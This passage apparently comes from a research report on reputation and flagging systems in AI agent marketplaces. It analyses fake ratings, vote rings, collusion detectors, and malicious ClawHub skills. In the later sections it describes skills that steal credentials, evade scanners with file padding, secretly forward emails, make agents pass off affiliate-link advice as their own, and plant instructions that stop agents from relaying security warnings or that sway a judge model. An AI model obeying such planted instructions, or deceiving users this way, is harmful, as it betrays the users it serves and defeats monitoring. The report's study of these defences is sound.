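The behavioural measures would not rule out collusion by the company either. Xiong and colleagues use two: the number of different agents rated divided by the number of ratings, and the share of ratings that repeat an earlier pairing of reviewer and agent. After one round of checks, the company's values are 1 and 0, which match what the paper calls a *queue sweep*, where a group works through many agents and gives each the same score and tags. After 30 daily rounds, the values are 0.03 and 0.97, which match *repeated targeting*, the pattern in the Ethereum case.

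Such companies may well account for some of the flagged ratings. Common tags on Base include "contractrisk" and "counterparty", which sound like the output of automated risk scanners.

The payment records raise the same doubt. On Base, 770 ratings include a claimed proof of payment, and the flag marked 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claims are worthless because anyone can fill in the field. But their appendix shows that 669 of these ratings carry a payment code that matches a real x402 payment, nearly always into the escrow account of a marketplace for agent jobs. The flag left only 57 of the 770 unmarked, so at least 612 flagged ratings match a real payment. The reviewers may have copied the codes from the public record or paid their own agents, or they may be real customers whose wallets the same platform funded.

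The share of agents left with no ratings is especially sensitive to genuine ratings being flagged by mistake, because a single genuine rating removes an agent from that group. An agent with four flagged ratings, each with a 20% chance of being genuine, has a 59% chance of having at least one genuine rating if the errors are independent. If the four reviewers belong to one group, and the flag is either right or wrong about the whole group, the chance is only 20%. Without an error rate, it's hard to know how far correcting these mistakes would lower the 86.8% for Base.

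### Customers, token rewards or a full registry

An agent's owner might fake ratings to win customers, to collect token rewards for activity, or to make a registry look busy. The blockchain does not record motives, but it shows which agents received the flagged ratings. The first three rows of the table give, for each type of agent, the share of rated agents with at least one flagged rating. The last row gives the median effect of flagged ratings on the scores of agents that also had unflagged ones.

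| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid registration file and a declared service | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Valid registration file, no service | 38% | 81% | 94% |
| No registration file | 9% | 82% | 98% |
| Effect on scores of agents with a service | +15.9 | −7.1 | 0.0 |

The flagged ratings on Ethereum are consistent with an attempt to win customers. They went mainly to agents that had something to sell, and raised those agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points. At that median, an agent that shows a score of 95 would have about 79 without them.

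The 15.9-point difference covers only 144 agents, and part of it may come from mixed scales. ERC-8004 lets each reviewer choose what a score means. On Ethereum, 268 ratings have the tag "reachable", and most of them are a 1 for "yes". Averaging that 1 with a rating of 100 gives 50.5. If flagged reviewers tend to score out of 100 and others tend to post a 1 for "yes", removing the flagged ratings lowers the average even if all of those ratings were honest. Xiong and colleagues show that raw ERC-8004 scores are not comparable, and this problem also affects their measure of inflation.

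The same explanation does not fit Base. Flagged reviewers there rated 11,618 agents that have no registration file, so customers could find no description or advertised service for them. For agents with a service and some unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically left the score unchanged. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as automated seeding of the whole registry, but a scanner that rates every registered agent would produce the same figures.

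On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings typically lowered scores, so they seem unlikely to have been meant to attract customers. Token rewards are a possible motive. Xiong and colleagues examined the web services that agents on this chain declare and found that 83.3% of the descriptions concerned rewards and "task farming", meaning repetitive tasks done to earn rewards. However, these descriptions show only what the agents advertise, and nothing in the data connects a reward to a particular rating.

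### Fake payments

Requiring a payment with every rating would make fake ratings harder to produce, but many agent payments look artificial too. Ling and colleagues classified 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. They count a payment as fictitious if a wallet pays itself or if both wallets belong to a group that money never leaves. By this definition, 21.2% of the payments and 54% of the total value were fictitious.

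Another 63.8% were payments between wallets that the researchers had linked, mostly through a shared funder, in groups that were not completely closed. These could be fake sales or a wallet platform's own bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services they could name. Genuine trade therefore totals somewhere between that figure and the $20.3 million that they could not show to be fictitious.

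In most of this activity, many wallets pay one central account, rather than paying one another in a ring. In a fictitious cluster, the central account then sends the money back to the wallet that funded the payers. This return is an ordinary transfer, so a search for loops among x402 payments alone would miss it.

The *facilitators*, companies that process x402 payments, cover the network fees for the payers. Ling and colleagues estimate that these fees came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. An attacker on a payment-based system such as Anduin may therefore avoid the fee of 1.7 cents per payment included in the earlier cost estimates. Ling and colleagues link the payment volume to incentives because its largest jumps and drops came from operators starting and stopping their own campaigns.

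### Downloads that carried malware

The motive is much clearer on ClawHub, the main marketplace for *skills*, which are instructions that let the OpenClaw agent do new tasks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which the firm Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. The attackers published skills under names that resembled popular ones, then inflated their download counts and ratings so that they ranked above the legitimate versions. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

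By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

Downloads affect search ranking on ClawHub. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) models a skill's ranking score as the sum of two query-match scores and a popularity term, 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). If the logarithm is natural, a skill with 579 downloads, the average in the paper's sample, gets 0.51 points for popularity, and one with 4,000 gets 0.66. Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred downloads, so an attacker needs fairly few to raise a new skill's popularity score to about the average skill's.

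The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless-looking skill to demonstrate that download counts can be faked. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?* reproduces the skill's description, which includes the statement that download counts "can be trivially inflated". According to ClawSouls, a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, O'Reilly used bots to push the skill past 4,000 downloads and into first place, and developers in seven countries ran it.

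No one knows how many other skills have fake downloads. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 46.9% of all downloads, but genuine demand for a few popular skills could produce the same concentration.

### Few votes on Moltbook

Researchers have found that votes on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, would be easy to manipulate, but they have not documented a vote ring there. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, so a single fake upvote lifts a post above more than half of the others. Downvotes on posts came to 0.6% of upvotes, compared with a typical 10–20% of all votes on Reddit, so honest voters do little to correct an inflated score.

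Some agents may seek votes for rewards. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) sorted 20,040 Moltbook posts by topic and found a cluster of 295 about voting in a hackathon and minting tokens. The study did not trace who voted for whom, so it does not show whether agents traded votes or only asked for them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) warns that a group of malicious agents might use fake votes to attract real ones, because AI agents tend to follow the majority in controlled experiments. The paper does not measure whether this happens on Moltbook.

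### How many buyers were misled?

None of these studies measures how many people or agents chose a worse service because of a faked score. Xiong and colleagues leave the question to future work. Blockchain data alone is not enough to answer it, because the blockchain records when a rating is submitted but normally not when a program reads one. To measure the harm, a researcher would need logs from the buyers, or from a marketplace that recorded which scores it showed before each sale.

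ClawHavoc comes closest to showing harm, since its skills were built to steal. But the number of malicious skills doesn't measure how many victims there were, and some victims may have found a skill by its familiar name without looking at its rank.

The sums at risk on ERC-8004 may still be small. Among Base agents with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to them, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, and it excludes payments through escrow or wallets that agents share.

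## What does a flag do to a score, and how strong can it be?

In TrustFlow, a flag is a negative endorsement scaled down by a weight β. Scores are proven to converge only if β is below 0.176 at the usual damping factor of 0.85, which makes a flag less than a fifth as strong as an endorsement from the same agent. Within that limit, reporters can never take more reputation from a vote ring than they hold. Other systems freeze a flagged agent's score, hide the agent from buyers or take its deposit.

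### Who files flags, and what happens next

Customers and other agents file flags after judging a piece of work. An automated detector usually has data only on who dealt with whom, so it can act before anyone complains, but it can only infer the reason for a pattern.

*Subtracting* from the score is the mildest effect, since the agent stays in the market and can earn the points back. A *freeze* stops the score from changing until somebody reviews the case. If buyers can still see the frozen score, a ring that has already inflated its scores loses little. *Hiding* the agent removes it from search results, which cuts off its income and its chance to collect better ratings. *Forfeiting* a stake takes away something the agent put up in advance, usually money.

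*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain system for calls and payments between agents. Lost disputes count against an agent's score. Buyers can search for agents above a minimum score, which hides the rest. Two agents that share a payment channel both lose money if they sign conflicting balances. The operator that puts transactions in order loses its deposit if a recalculation shows it recorded a false result.

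Forfeiture is the hardest effect to trigger because it requires proof that a computer can check. Ruan and Zhang note that a language model's output usually can't be checked this way, since the same request can produce a different answer each time. For example, the system can prove that a finance agent broke the payment rules, but not that its balance sheet is made up.

### Two automated detectors

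Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network of language models that answer the same question and then rank one another's answers. To find colluders, the network records how often model *i* puts model *j* in the top half. With 35 models, the number in their main test, random ranking would give about 51%. The penalty starts at 1.2 times the random rate, or 62%. Above that, the network multiplies *j*'s weight by

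exp(−λ × (support rate − threshold))

where λ is typically 10 to 20. If *i* always puts *j* in the top half, the factor is 0.022 at λ = 10, so *j* keeps about 2% of its weight. A model whose reputation falls below a minimum is reset to zero and has to retake the entrance tests.

This rule could easily mistake quality for collusion. If a model's answers belong in the top half 80% of the time, an honest judge that ranks perfectly will support it 80% of the time, and the factor will be 0.16. Larin and colleagues call the pattern "mutual support", but the formula uses support in one direction only, so *j* doesn't have to support the judge in return. The network also groups models by expertise and sends each question to a whole group, so the same judges will keep supporting the group's best specialist.

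Colluders can avoid the penalty by supporting one another 61% of the time. Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations, fake identities could not make a profit when λ was above 10 and the entrance tests were long enough. But their revenue formula leaves out the threshold, so it cuts a colluder's weight to 0.6% even for a partner that supports it at the random rate. A network that applied this formula would wipe out its honest members' weight too.

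AGNT2's detector checks how an agent divides its calls among its partners. In many markets the division roughly follows *Zipf's law*, by which the most frequent partner gets twice as many calls as the second and three times as many as the third. Ruan and Zhang would flag agents that depart from this, for example by calling every partner equally often, and freeze their reputation pending review. The five finance agents would trigger the rule if each called each of its four partners 25 times.

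AGNT2 would freeze agents whose call counts don't fit Zipf's law, and that could include an honest agent with a fixed routine. Ruan and Zhang describe, as an example deployment, a content pipeline of eight independent services, including a web crawler, a topic classifier and a summariser. An agent that sends 1,000 articles through a fixed pipeline like this calls every service 1,000 times. A colluder that knows the rule can call its partners 48, 24, 16 and 12 times, which fits Zipf's law exactly. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that attackers can schedule fake calls to resemble normal traffic, and they describe the defence as statistical deterrence. AGNT2 has not been deployed, so nobody knows how many honest agents it would freeze.

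### Negative edges

TrustFlow builds flags into the propagation itself. Write *f_ij* for the share of agent *i*'s flag weight that it aims at agent *j*. Leaving out outside authority, the update becomes

R_j = α (Σ_i w_ij R_i − β Σ_i f_ij R_i) + (1 − α) T_j

The first sum is the same as before, and the second is the amount flags subtract. Both depend on the sender's score. Seliuchenko defines these negative edges for the version of TrustFlow that keeps a separate score for each field, so the problem with operators that stretch vectors doesn't arise.

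The convergence proof compares two sets of scores, as in the case without flags. Suppose they differ only in the score of one reporter, by 1. After a round, the scores of the agents it endorses differ by a total of α, and the scores of the agents it flags differ by a total of αβ. In the worst case these gaps add up to α(1 + β). If that is below 1, every round brings the two sets of scores closer together, and they end at the same fixed point. The condition is therefore

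α(1 + β) < 1, or β < (1 − α)/α

At α = 0.85 the limit is 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. At α = 0.5 a flag could be as strong as an endorsement, but at α = 0.95 the limit is only 0.053. Flags must therefore be weakest when the damping factor is high, which is also when rings gain the most.

Seliuchenko's example uses β = 0.15, which gives a factor of 0.85 × 1.15 = 0.9775. This is close to 1, so the guaranteed convergence is slow. Shrinking a gap to a ten-thousandth of its size could take 405 rounds, compared with 57 without flags.

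The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. If no reputation flows from the flagged agents back to the reporters, then once the reporters' scores have settled, their flags subtract a fixed amount each round. The scores then converge however large β is.

Above the limit, two hostile groups can end with very different scores even if they start almost equal. Suppose two groups of five agents, each agent with a base trust of 1, endorse only their own members and flag only the other group. While both groups have positive scores, the difference between their totals is multiplied by α(1 + β) in every round. This factor reaches 1 at β = 0.176, so the limit is exact in this example. At β = 0.15 the difference shrinks, and each group ends with a total of 2.70. At β = 0.2 it grows by 2% a round. If scores can't go below zero, the group that started slightly ahead ends with a total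 of 5 and the other with 0.

### A flag against the ring

Return to the five finance agents, which endorse one another in a closed loop and have a score of 1 each. A reporter with a score of 1 aims all its flag weight at the first member. At β = 0.15, this removes 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 per round directly. The first member then passes less reputation to the second, which passes less to the third, and so on around the loop. At the fixed point the whole ring has lost

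0.1275 / (1 − 0.85) = 0.85

The loop multiplies losses by 6.67, just as it does gains. The table shows how the loss is divided and includes two cases with five reporters who each have a score of 1.

| Score | No flags | One reporter flags the first member | Five reporters flag the first member | Five reporters flag one member each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
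| Second | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Total | 5.00 | 4.15 | 1.29 | 0.75 |

In the fourth column, the fifth reporter has only part of its effect, because the first member's score reaches zero and can't fall further. More flags against that member would leave the other four with the 1.29. Five reporters that each flag a different member would bring the ring down to 0.75, which is what its members would have had without endorsing one another.

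Flags are weak compared with endorsements. When an honest agent with a score of 1 endorses a ring member, it adds 5.67 to the ring's total. A reporter with the same score removes 0.85, so it takes nearly seven such reporters to cancel that endorsement.

Raising β helps only a little before the guarantee no longer holds. A reporter with score *R* removes αβ*R*/(1 − α) from a closed ring, which is exactly *R* at the limit of β = (1 − α)/α. The ring of five finance agents has a total score of 10.67 with one honest endorser, so reporters need a combined score of more than 10.67 to bring it to zero.

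### Severity that cancels

The proof assumes that each reporter's flag weights sum to 1. TrustFlow also gives each flag a raw weight based on the severity of the offence. A verified flag, backed by a cryptographically signed response, has six times the weight of an unverified one. Seliuchenko says this gives agents a strong incentive to adopt signing.

If the system divides each reporter's raw weights by their total, both multipliers cancel for a reporter with one target, just as a uniform discount on endorsements does. A complaint about untidy formatting, with a severity of 0.1, and a verified report of theft, with a severity of 0.95, then each remove 0.1275 per round from a target. Severity only affects how a reporter with several targets divides its fixed amount among them.

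A reporter therefore lowers an agent's score most when it flags only that agent. An auditor that finds ten equally serious cheats removes only 0.01275 per round from each one's score, and every new flag it files weakens the earlier ones. This gives the most diligent reporters the weakest flags, which is the opposite of what a market should want.

It's not clear that TrustFlow scales flag weights to sum to 1. That requirement appears only in the proof and in the numerical example that follows it. Elsewhere, Seliuchenko describes the flags as weighted by severity and by the reporter's reputation, and the sixfold multiplier makes little sense if the scaling usually cancels it. But without that scaling, the guarantee fails at β = 0.15. A reporter with one verified flag of full severity would have a flag weight of 6, and the factor in the proof would be 0.85 × (1 + 0.15 × 6), or 1.6. To restore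 the guarantee for that reporter, β would have to be below 0.029.

A designer can keep both the severity scale and the guarantee by capping each reporter's total flag weight at 1 instead of always dividing by the total. The proof only requires the weights to sum to *at most* 1. Suppose a verified flag of full severity counts as 1, an unverified one counts as a sixth, and the system scales a reporter's flags down only when they add up to more than 1. The verified report of theft then removes 0.121 per round, and an unverified complaint with a severity of 0.1 removes 0.002. The system would still scale down flags from prolific reporters.

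### Why scores stop at zero

Enough flags can push an agent's score below zero, which reverses the effect of the flags and endorsements it gives. If an agent with a score of −1 flags a partner, it adds 0.1275 to the partner's score in every round, because the two minus signs cancel. If it endorses a competitor, it subtracts 0.85 from the competitor's score. A ring could deliberately push one identity's score below zero, then use that identity to flag partners and endorse competitors.

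TrustFlow prevents this with a floor at zero. Seliuchenko writes that the floor applies "post-iteration", which could mean after every round or once at the end. It has to be after every round, because a floor applied only at the end would hide negative scores from buyers after those scores had already raised and lowered everyone else's. Seliuchenko's justification, that cutting scores off at zero can't move two sets of scores further apart, also fits a floor in every round.

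### Earlier ways to spread distrust

*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes the same problem with signs on Epinions, a product review site that paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews. Epinions added a distrust button about six months after launch, partly because reviewers were gaming the system. If distrust is a negative value and values are multiplied along a chain, the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. Guha and colleagues point out that a loop with an odd number of distrust links would even lead a user to distrust himself.

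They compared three approaches on 841,372 ratings of trust or distrust among 131,829 users. The first ignores distrust. The second, *one-step distrust*, passes trust along chains of users but applies distrust only to its immediate target. The third passes both along chains. In each test, they hid one rating and tried to predict it from the others. The table shows the share of wrong predictions on a balanced sample of 996 ratings, where guessing would be wrong half the time. It covers only the method that used just the end of each chain, with the most accurate way of turning scores into yes-or-no predictions.

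| | Trust follows direct links only | Trust also spreads through shared contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust ignored | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| One-step distrust | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Distrust travels | 20.6% | 18.0% |

One-step distrust did best in this test. With direct links, which are closest to TrustFlow's endorsements, letting distrust spread from user to user was worse than ignoring it. Results were mixed when the researchers combined chains of different lengths. The test measured how well each approach predicts users' opinions of one another. Nobody knew which users were cheating, so it doesn't show which approach is best against a ring.

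In the ring, a one-step flag would take 0.1275 from the first finance agent and leave the other four with all the reputation they had received from it. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) similarly object in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* that subtracting distrust after trust has spread is too late. Their rule applies distrust during propagation and sets any negative total to zero in the same step. An agent with a score of zero then has no influence through either its endorsements or its flags.

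Borgs and colleagues reject the idea that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. A cheat may say anything that serves its purpose, so doing the opposite of what it recommends is no safer than following it. They also show that, under the multiplying rule, the effect of a recommendation passed through a chain of distrust links depends on whether the number of links is odd or even, which is hard to justify. They prove that their own rule is the only one that satisfies six conditions, one of which is that an agent nobody trusts can't affect the result.

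TrustFlow with a floor in every round behaves much like this rule, except that it budgets flags separately from endorsements. In Borgs and colleagues' system, trust and distrust share a single budget, so an agent that puts 30% of its weight on distrust has only 70% left for trust. TrustFlow gives each agent a full budget for endorsements and a second budget, of size β, for flags. β needs a limit only because of that second budget. With a shared budget, a gap in one agent's score can never spread to more than α in total, and the update converges however the agent divides its weight.

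This permits much stronger flags. With damping added, a reporter with a score of 1 that uses its whole budget to flag the first finance agent removes 0.85 per round. That lowers the target's score to zero and the ring's total to 1.29, a result that required five reporters in TrustFlow. However, the reporter then has no budget left for endorsements, so honest agents that relied on its support lose reputation. A shared budget also makes a mistaken or malicious flag more powerful.

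Any rule that works during propagation can also hurt bystanders. If the first finance agent also endorses an honest data supplier, a flag against the agent lowers the supplier's score, though less than the agent's. SumUp has a similar side effect because it penalizes every link along the path to a bad voter.

### TrustFlow's flagging test

Seliuchenko reports that flagging two malicious agents at a severity of 0.95 reduced their reputation by 60–66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. The paper refers to its section on attacks for details, but the flags there have a severity of 0.5. The paper doesn't give the number of reporters, their scores or the value of β in the test.

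The percentage also depends on how much reputation the targets had. At β = 0.15, taking 60% from a closed pair with a total score of 2 requires reporters with a combined score of about 1.4. The same reporters would take only 11% from the five finance agents with their one honest endorser, because flags subtract a fixed amount and that ring's total score is 10.67. The test therefore provides little evidence about how flags would affect a ring that has attracted real customers.

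Seliuchenko created the two malicious agents in the test and flagged exactly those two, so the 60–66% is the effect of correct flags.

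## What happens when flags are false, late or missing?

When misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest agents than dishonest ones. Requiring several reports before acting filters out honest mistakes, but a vote ring can file as many reports as required. If a flag comes late, a cheating agent can keep serving customers until somebody acts, and it can then return under another name. Many victims never file a flag, because they don't know anything went wrong.

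### Mostly honest suspects

Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, 20 of them malicious, and a detector flags 90% of the malicious agents and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18 malicious agents and 49 honest ones, so only 27% of the flagged agents are malicious. False flags outnumber correct ones because the market has far more honest agents than malicious ones.

Now let ten reporters judge every agent independently, each as accurate as the detector, and act only when at least three of them file a flag. Nearly every malicious agent still gets three flags. The chance that an honest agent does is

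1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 1.15%

About 11 honest agents now reach the threshold along with the 20 malicious ones, and precision rises to 64%. If two flags out of ten were enough, precision would be 19%, lower than with a single reporter, because ten reporters have more chances to flag an honest agent by mistake.

Precision also depends on how common misconduct is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills for coding agents from two community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The share was much higher on ClawHub, where Koi Security's audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). The table shows how many flags would be correct at these rates, with the same reporters as before.

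| Malicious share | One reporter | Three of ten | Four of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 3% | 12% | 61% |
| 2% | 27% | 64% | 95% |
| 12% | 71% | 92% | 99% |

Real detectors show the same drop in precision. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) caught 92% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones on a benchmark with 100 of each, for a precision of 95%. When run on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, or 65%. Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flags on the ClawHub registry but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory. A buyer who knew only the benchmark precision would trust flags from both registries equally.

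(The base rate doesn't explain everything here. A 5% error rate would have produced about 7,500 false flags across the seven registries, and there were 220. The benchmark's harmless skills were probably harder to judge than most.)

Other scanners would do much worse in a market with few malicious agents. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 96% of the malicious skills in the same benchmark but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. If 2% of agents were malicious, only 8% of its flags would be correct.

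### Reporters that make the same mistakes

The 64% figure depends on reporters making mistakes independently of one another. In practice, some honest agents look suspicious. Liu and colleagues ran in a sandbox every skill that matched a suspicious pattern, and reviewers confirmed only 157 of the 762 whose behaviour called for manual review. Most of the others were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. Ten reporters may all flag a tool like that for the same reason.

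If half of each reporter's false flags come from mistakes that all ten reporters make together, and the other half are independent, requiring three flags gives a precision of only 43%. Requiring more flags hardly helps, because a shared mistake produces ten at once, and precision stays below about 45% at any threshold. Having ten reporters is no better than having one if they share all their mistakes.

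Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share some mistakes, though nobody seems to have measured how many in a reputation system. *MalSkills* reports that its detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills when it used GPT-5.3-Codex and 24% when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model clearly affects how often a reporter errs, but this comparison doesn't show whether two reporters on the same model would err about the same agents.

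Counting votes is also less reliable when reporters examine different things. *Context Matters* (2026) compared several skill scanners and found that most flagged skills were flagged by only one of them. A rule that required two scanners to agree would discard most of the flags, including any correct ones. *ClawHub Security Signals* points out that a skill can do harm through its written instructions as well as its code. A scanner that reads only the code may therefore disagree with one that reads the instructions, even when both work correctly.

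*Context Matters* also warns against adding up flags across a whole software project. A project with many skills has more chances to trigger a false alarm. At a 5% error rate, an honest project with 20 skills has a 64% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. An agent that offers many services faces the same problem.

### Slander by flag

One party decides what all of a ring's reports claim, so the reports are completely dependent on one another. If the rule requires three reports to remove an agent, any three colluding accounts can remove any agent in the market.

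ClawHub introduced a rule of this kind in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quotes its documentation: "Skills with more than 3 unique reports are auto-hidden by default." Any signed-in user could file a report, so four accounts could hide a skill. Each user could have up to 20 reports active at a time. If each of the five finance agents had an account, their 100 active reports could hide 25 competitors at once.

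It is unclear whether this rule still applies. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the marketplace's policy page, gives no threshold. It warns that abusing reporting can lead to action against the account, but that is a weak deterrent if an attacker can discard its accounts.

Raising the threshold doesn't help much either. A ring only needs to add a few more accounts, while honest victims, who don't know one another, have to wait for more people to be harmed.

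Weighting each flag by the reporter's reputation, as TrustFlow does, stops a crowd of new accounts because they have hardly any reputation, but it makes an established ring's flags stronger. Suppose five honest specialists subcontract to one another in a loop and each have a score of 1, the same as the five finance agents. If each finance agent flags a different specialist at a flag weight β of 0.15, the specialists' total score falls from 5 to 0.75.

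If the finance agents did not endorse one another, each would have a score of 0.15, and the same flags would leave the specialists with 4.36. The loop multiplies the damage by 6.67, the same factor by which it amplifies the ring's reputation. Because TrustFlow budgets flags separately, the ring can file them without giving up any endorsements. When the specialists' scores fall, their own flags against the ring also carry less weight.

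### Harm before anyone acts

An agent handles 200 calls a day, and 30% of them harm the customer. A flag arrives after three days, and the operator takes another day to act on it. By then the agent has made

200 × 0.30 × (3 + 1) = 240

harmful calls. If the operator acts by lowering the agent's score and recomputes scores once a day, the change waits another half-day on average, which adds 30. A buyer that relies on a day-old copy of the scores may be exposed for one more day, which adds up to 60 across the market.

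Seliuchenko estimates that updating 100,000 agents takes about five seconds on a single processor core, so the delay comes from how often the operator runs the update. Stored copies of scores are harder to control. In Cairn, Chard and colleagues found that a live score drifts smoothly as ratings age, while a stored one stays fixed until the next rating and then jumps. They advise buyers to treat a score as a dated observation and check it again before acting.

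Removal times on skill marketplaces vary widely. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reported 520 leaking or malicious skills to the registry SkillsMP. The registry's maintainers began to deal with them within 48 hours and later removed all 83 that the researchers had confirmed as malicious. At a rate of 60 harmful calls a day, a 48-hour delay allows 120 such calls.

ClawHub was much slower with a skill called omnicogg, which installed password-stealing software. JFrog disclosed it publicly in March 2026, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found it still downloadable in mid-May, at least six weeks later. The skill's author had put the malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of filler after it, because many scanners skip very large files. VirusTotal, one of ClawHub's scanners, had returned a clean verdict. At 60 harmful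 calls a day, six weeks would add up to 2,520 harmful calls.

Both delays start when somebody reports the skill, so they leave out the time it took to notice the problem and any harm that continues after removal. According to Unit 42, some malicious skills on ClawHub set up a scheduled task that kept running after the user deleted the skill. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* describes a malicious skill, bybit-trading, whose copies remained after the maintainers banned its publisher. A search by name found four, and the code kept spreading through others.

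### Coming back under another name

The owner of a removed account can return under a new one. The *Technical Report* (2026) on threats in the agent skill ecosystem reports that attackers republished the same malicious skill under new names or new authors. On ClawHub, Unit 42 found two skills for stock traders that used the ClawHavoc campaign's method with a new server and new malware. ClawHub's automated check passed one and gave no verdict on the other. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace tied publications to verified identities, so nothing distinguished ClawHavoc's twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

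Suppose the agent in the example is active for *D* days before each removal and needs *r* days to return with a new identity. Over the long run, it makes

60 × D / (D + r)

harmful calls a day. Without any flags it would make 60.

| Days until removal | Returns after 1 day | Returns after 10 days | Returns after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Half a day | 20 | 3 | 1 |

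If the agent can return in a day, removing it after four days prevents only a fifth of the harm, and removing it after one day prevents half. Removing it after one day instead of four prevents 18 more harmful calls a day. If returning takes 30 days, the faster removal prevents only 5 more a day, because the long absences already prevent most of the harm.

The calculation assumes that each new identity gets 200 calls a day as soon as it appears. A reputation system can prevent this by giving newcomers low scores, but honest newcomers then wait just as long for customers. If a ring can quickly raise a new member's score, *r* is short again, so an undetected ring also makes flags less effective against any member that gets caught.

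### Victims who don't report

A customer can report only what it notices. Liu and colleagues found that 73% of the malicious skills had features that nobody could infer from their descriptions. One email skill secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. The messages still arrived, so the user saw nothing to report.

Unit 42 found a skill called money-radar that claimed to compare brokers and banks. It told the agent to recommend products through affiliate links, which the publisher could change at any time. A user who asked for a good broker received what looked like the agent's own expert advice. Even a careful user would have had to compare the advice with an independent source to find anything wrong.

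Agents are also weak reporters because a malicious skill can give instructions to the agent that should flag it. Liu and colleagues counted 119 cases of manipulated behaviour, which can stop an agent from passing security warnings to its user. A judge model may be vulnerable too. Chard and colleagues use a small language model to rate each tool call automatically from an excerpt of the tool's output, and the tool can place instructions in that output. Cairn's rules give any such attempt the lowest possible score, but this works only if the judge notices the attempt and doesn't obey it.

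Automated tests can miss delayed attacks, much as customers do. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for no more than 60 seconds at a time. They later reviewed a sample of 413 that they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 93% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. Another 2% were attacks that needed several sessions. They did not establish how many of the dormant triggers would have done harm, so the malicious share of the original suspects could be anywhere from about 5%, if none would have, to about 95%, if all would have.

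Even a victim who notices the cheating may have no reason to report it. The median x402 purchase costs one cent, while the median fee for a rating on Ethereum is 5.5 cents. If the report removes the cheat a day sooner, it saves other customers 60 bad purchases, worth 60 cents, but the reporter pays 5.5 cents and gets nothing back. An automatic report on a cheaper system avoids most of that cost, though the reporter may still fear a false flag in return.

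The delay is longer when fewer victims report. If one harmed customer in 20 files a report, the agent does about 80 harmful jobs before it reaches the threshold of four reports. At one in 200, the figure is about 800. The number of harmful jobs is the threshold divided by the chance that a victim reports, however busy the agent is.

Some flags are missing because the system has already cut off the agent's customers, as happened with Cairn's strict filter. A ring that slanders a competitor can rely on the same effect.

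### Burying a correct warning

A group can also make a flag disappear after someone files it. The best evidence comes from Community Notes, where volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write notes about misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it only if the ratings are good enough.

The algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from its raters' opinions. It models each rating as

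overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

and estimates the unknown values from all the ratings together. If only one political side likes a note, the last term explains most of the praise. If both sides like it, the algorithm attributes the praise to the note's helpfulness. It publishes the note if the estimated helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and the leaning is not too strong.

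Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran this open-source algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes with 1.84 million ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. They knew the true helpfulness of every note, which is unknown on the real platform. In their baseline test, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes, even without dishonest raters.

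They then added raters who marked down any note they considered helpful. When these made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes, and the bad raters did not have to coordinate to cause this.

A coordinated group making up about 20% of raters attacked only notes with one political leaning. It suppressed every helpful note on that side and left the other side almost unaffected. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, a group as small as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes it targeted.

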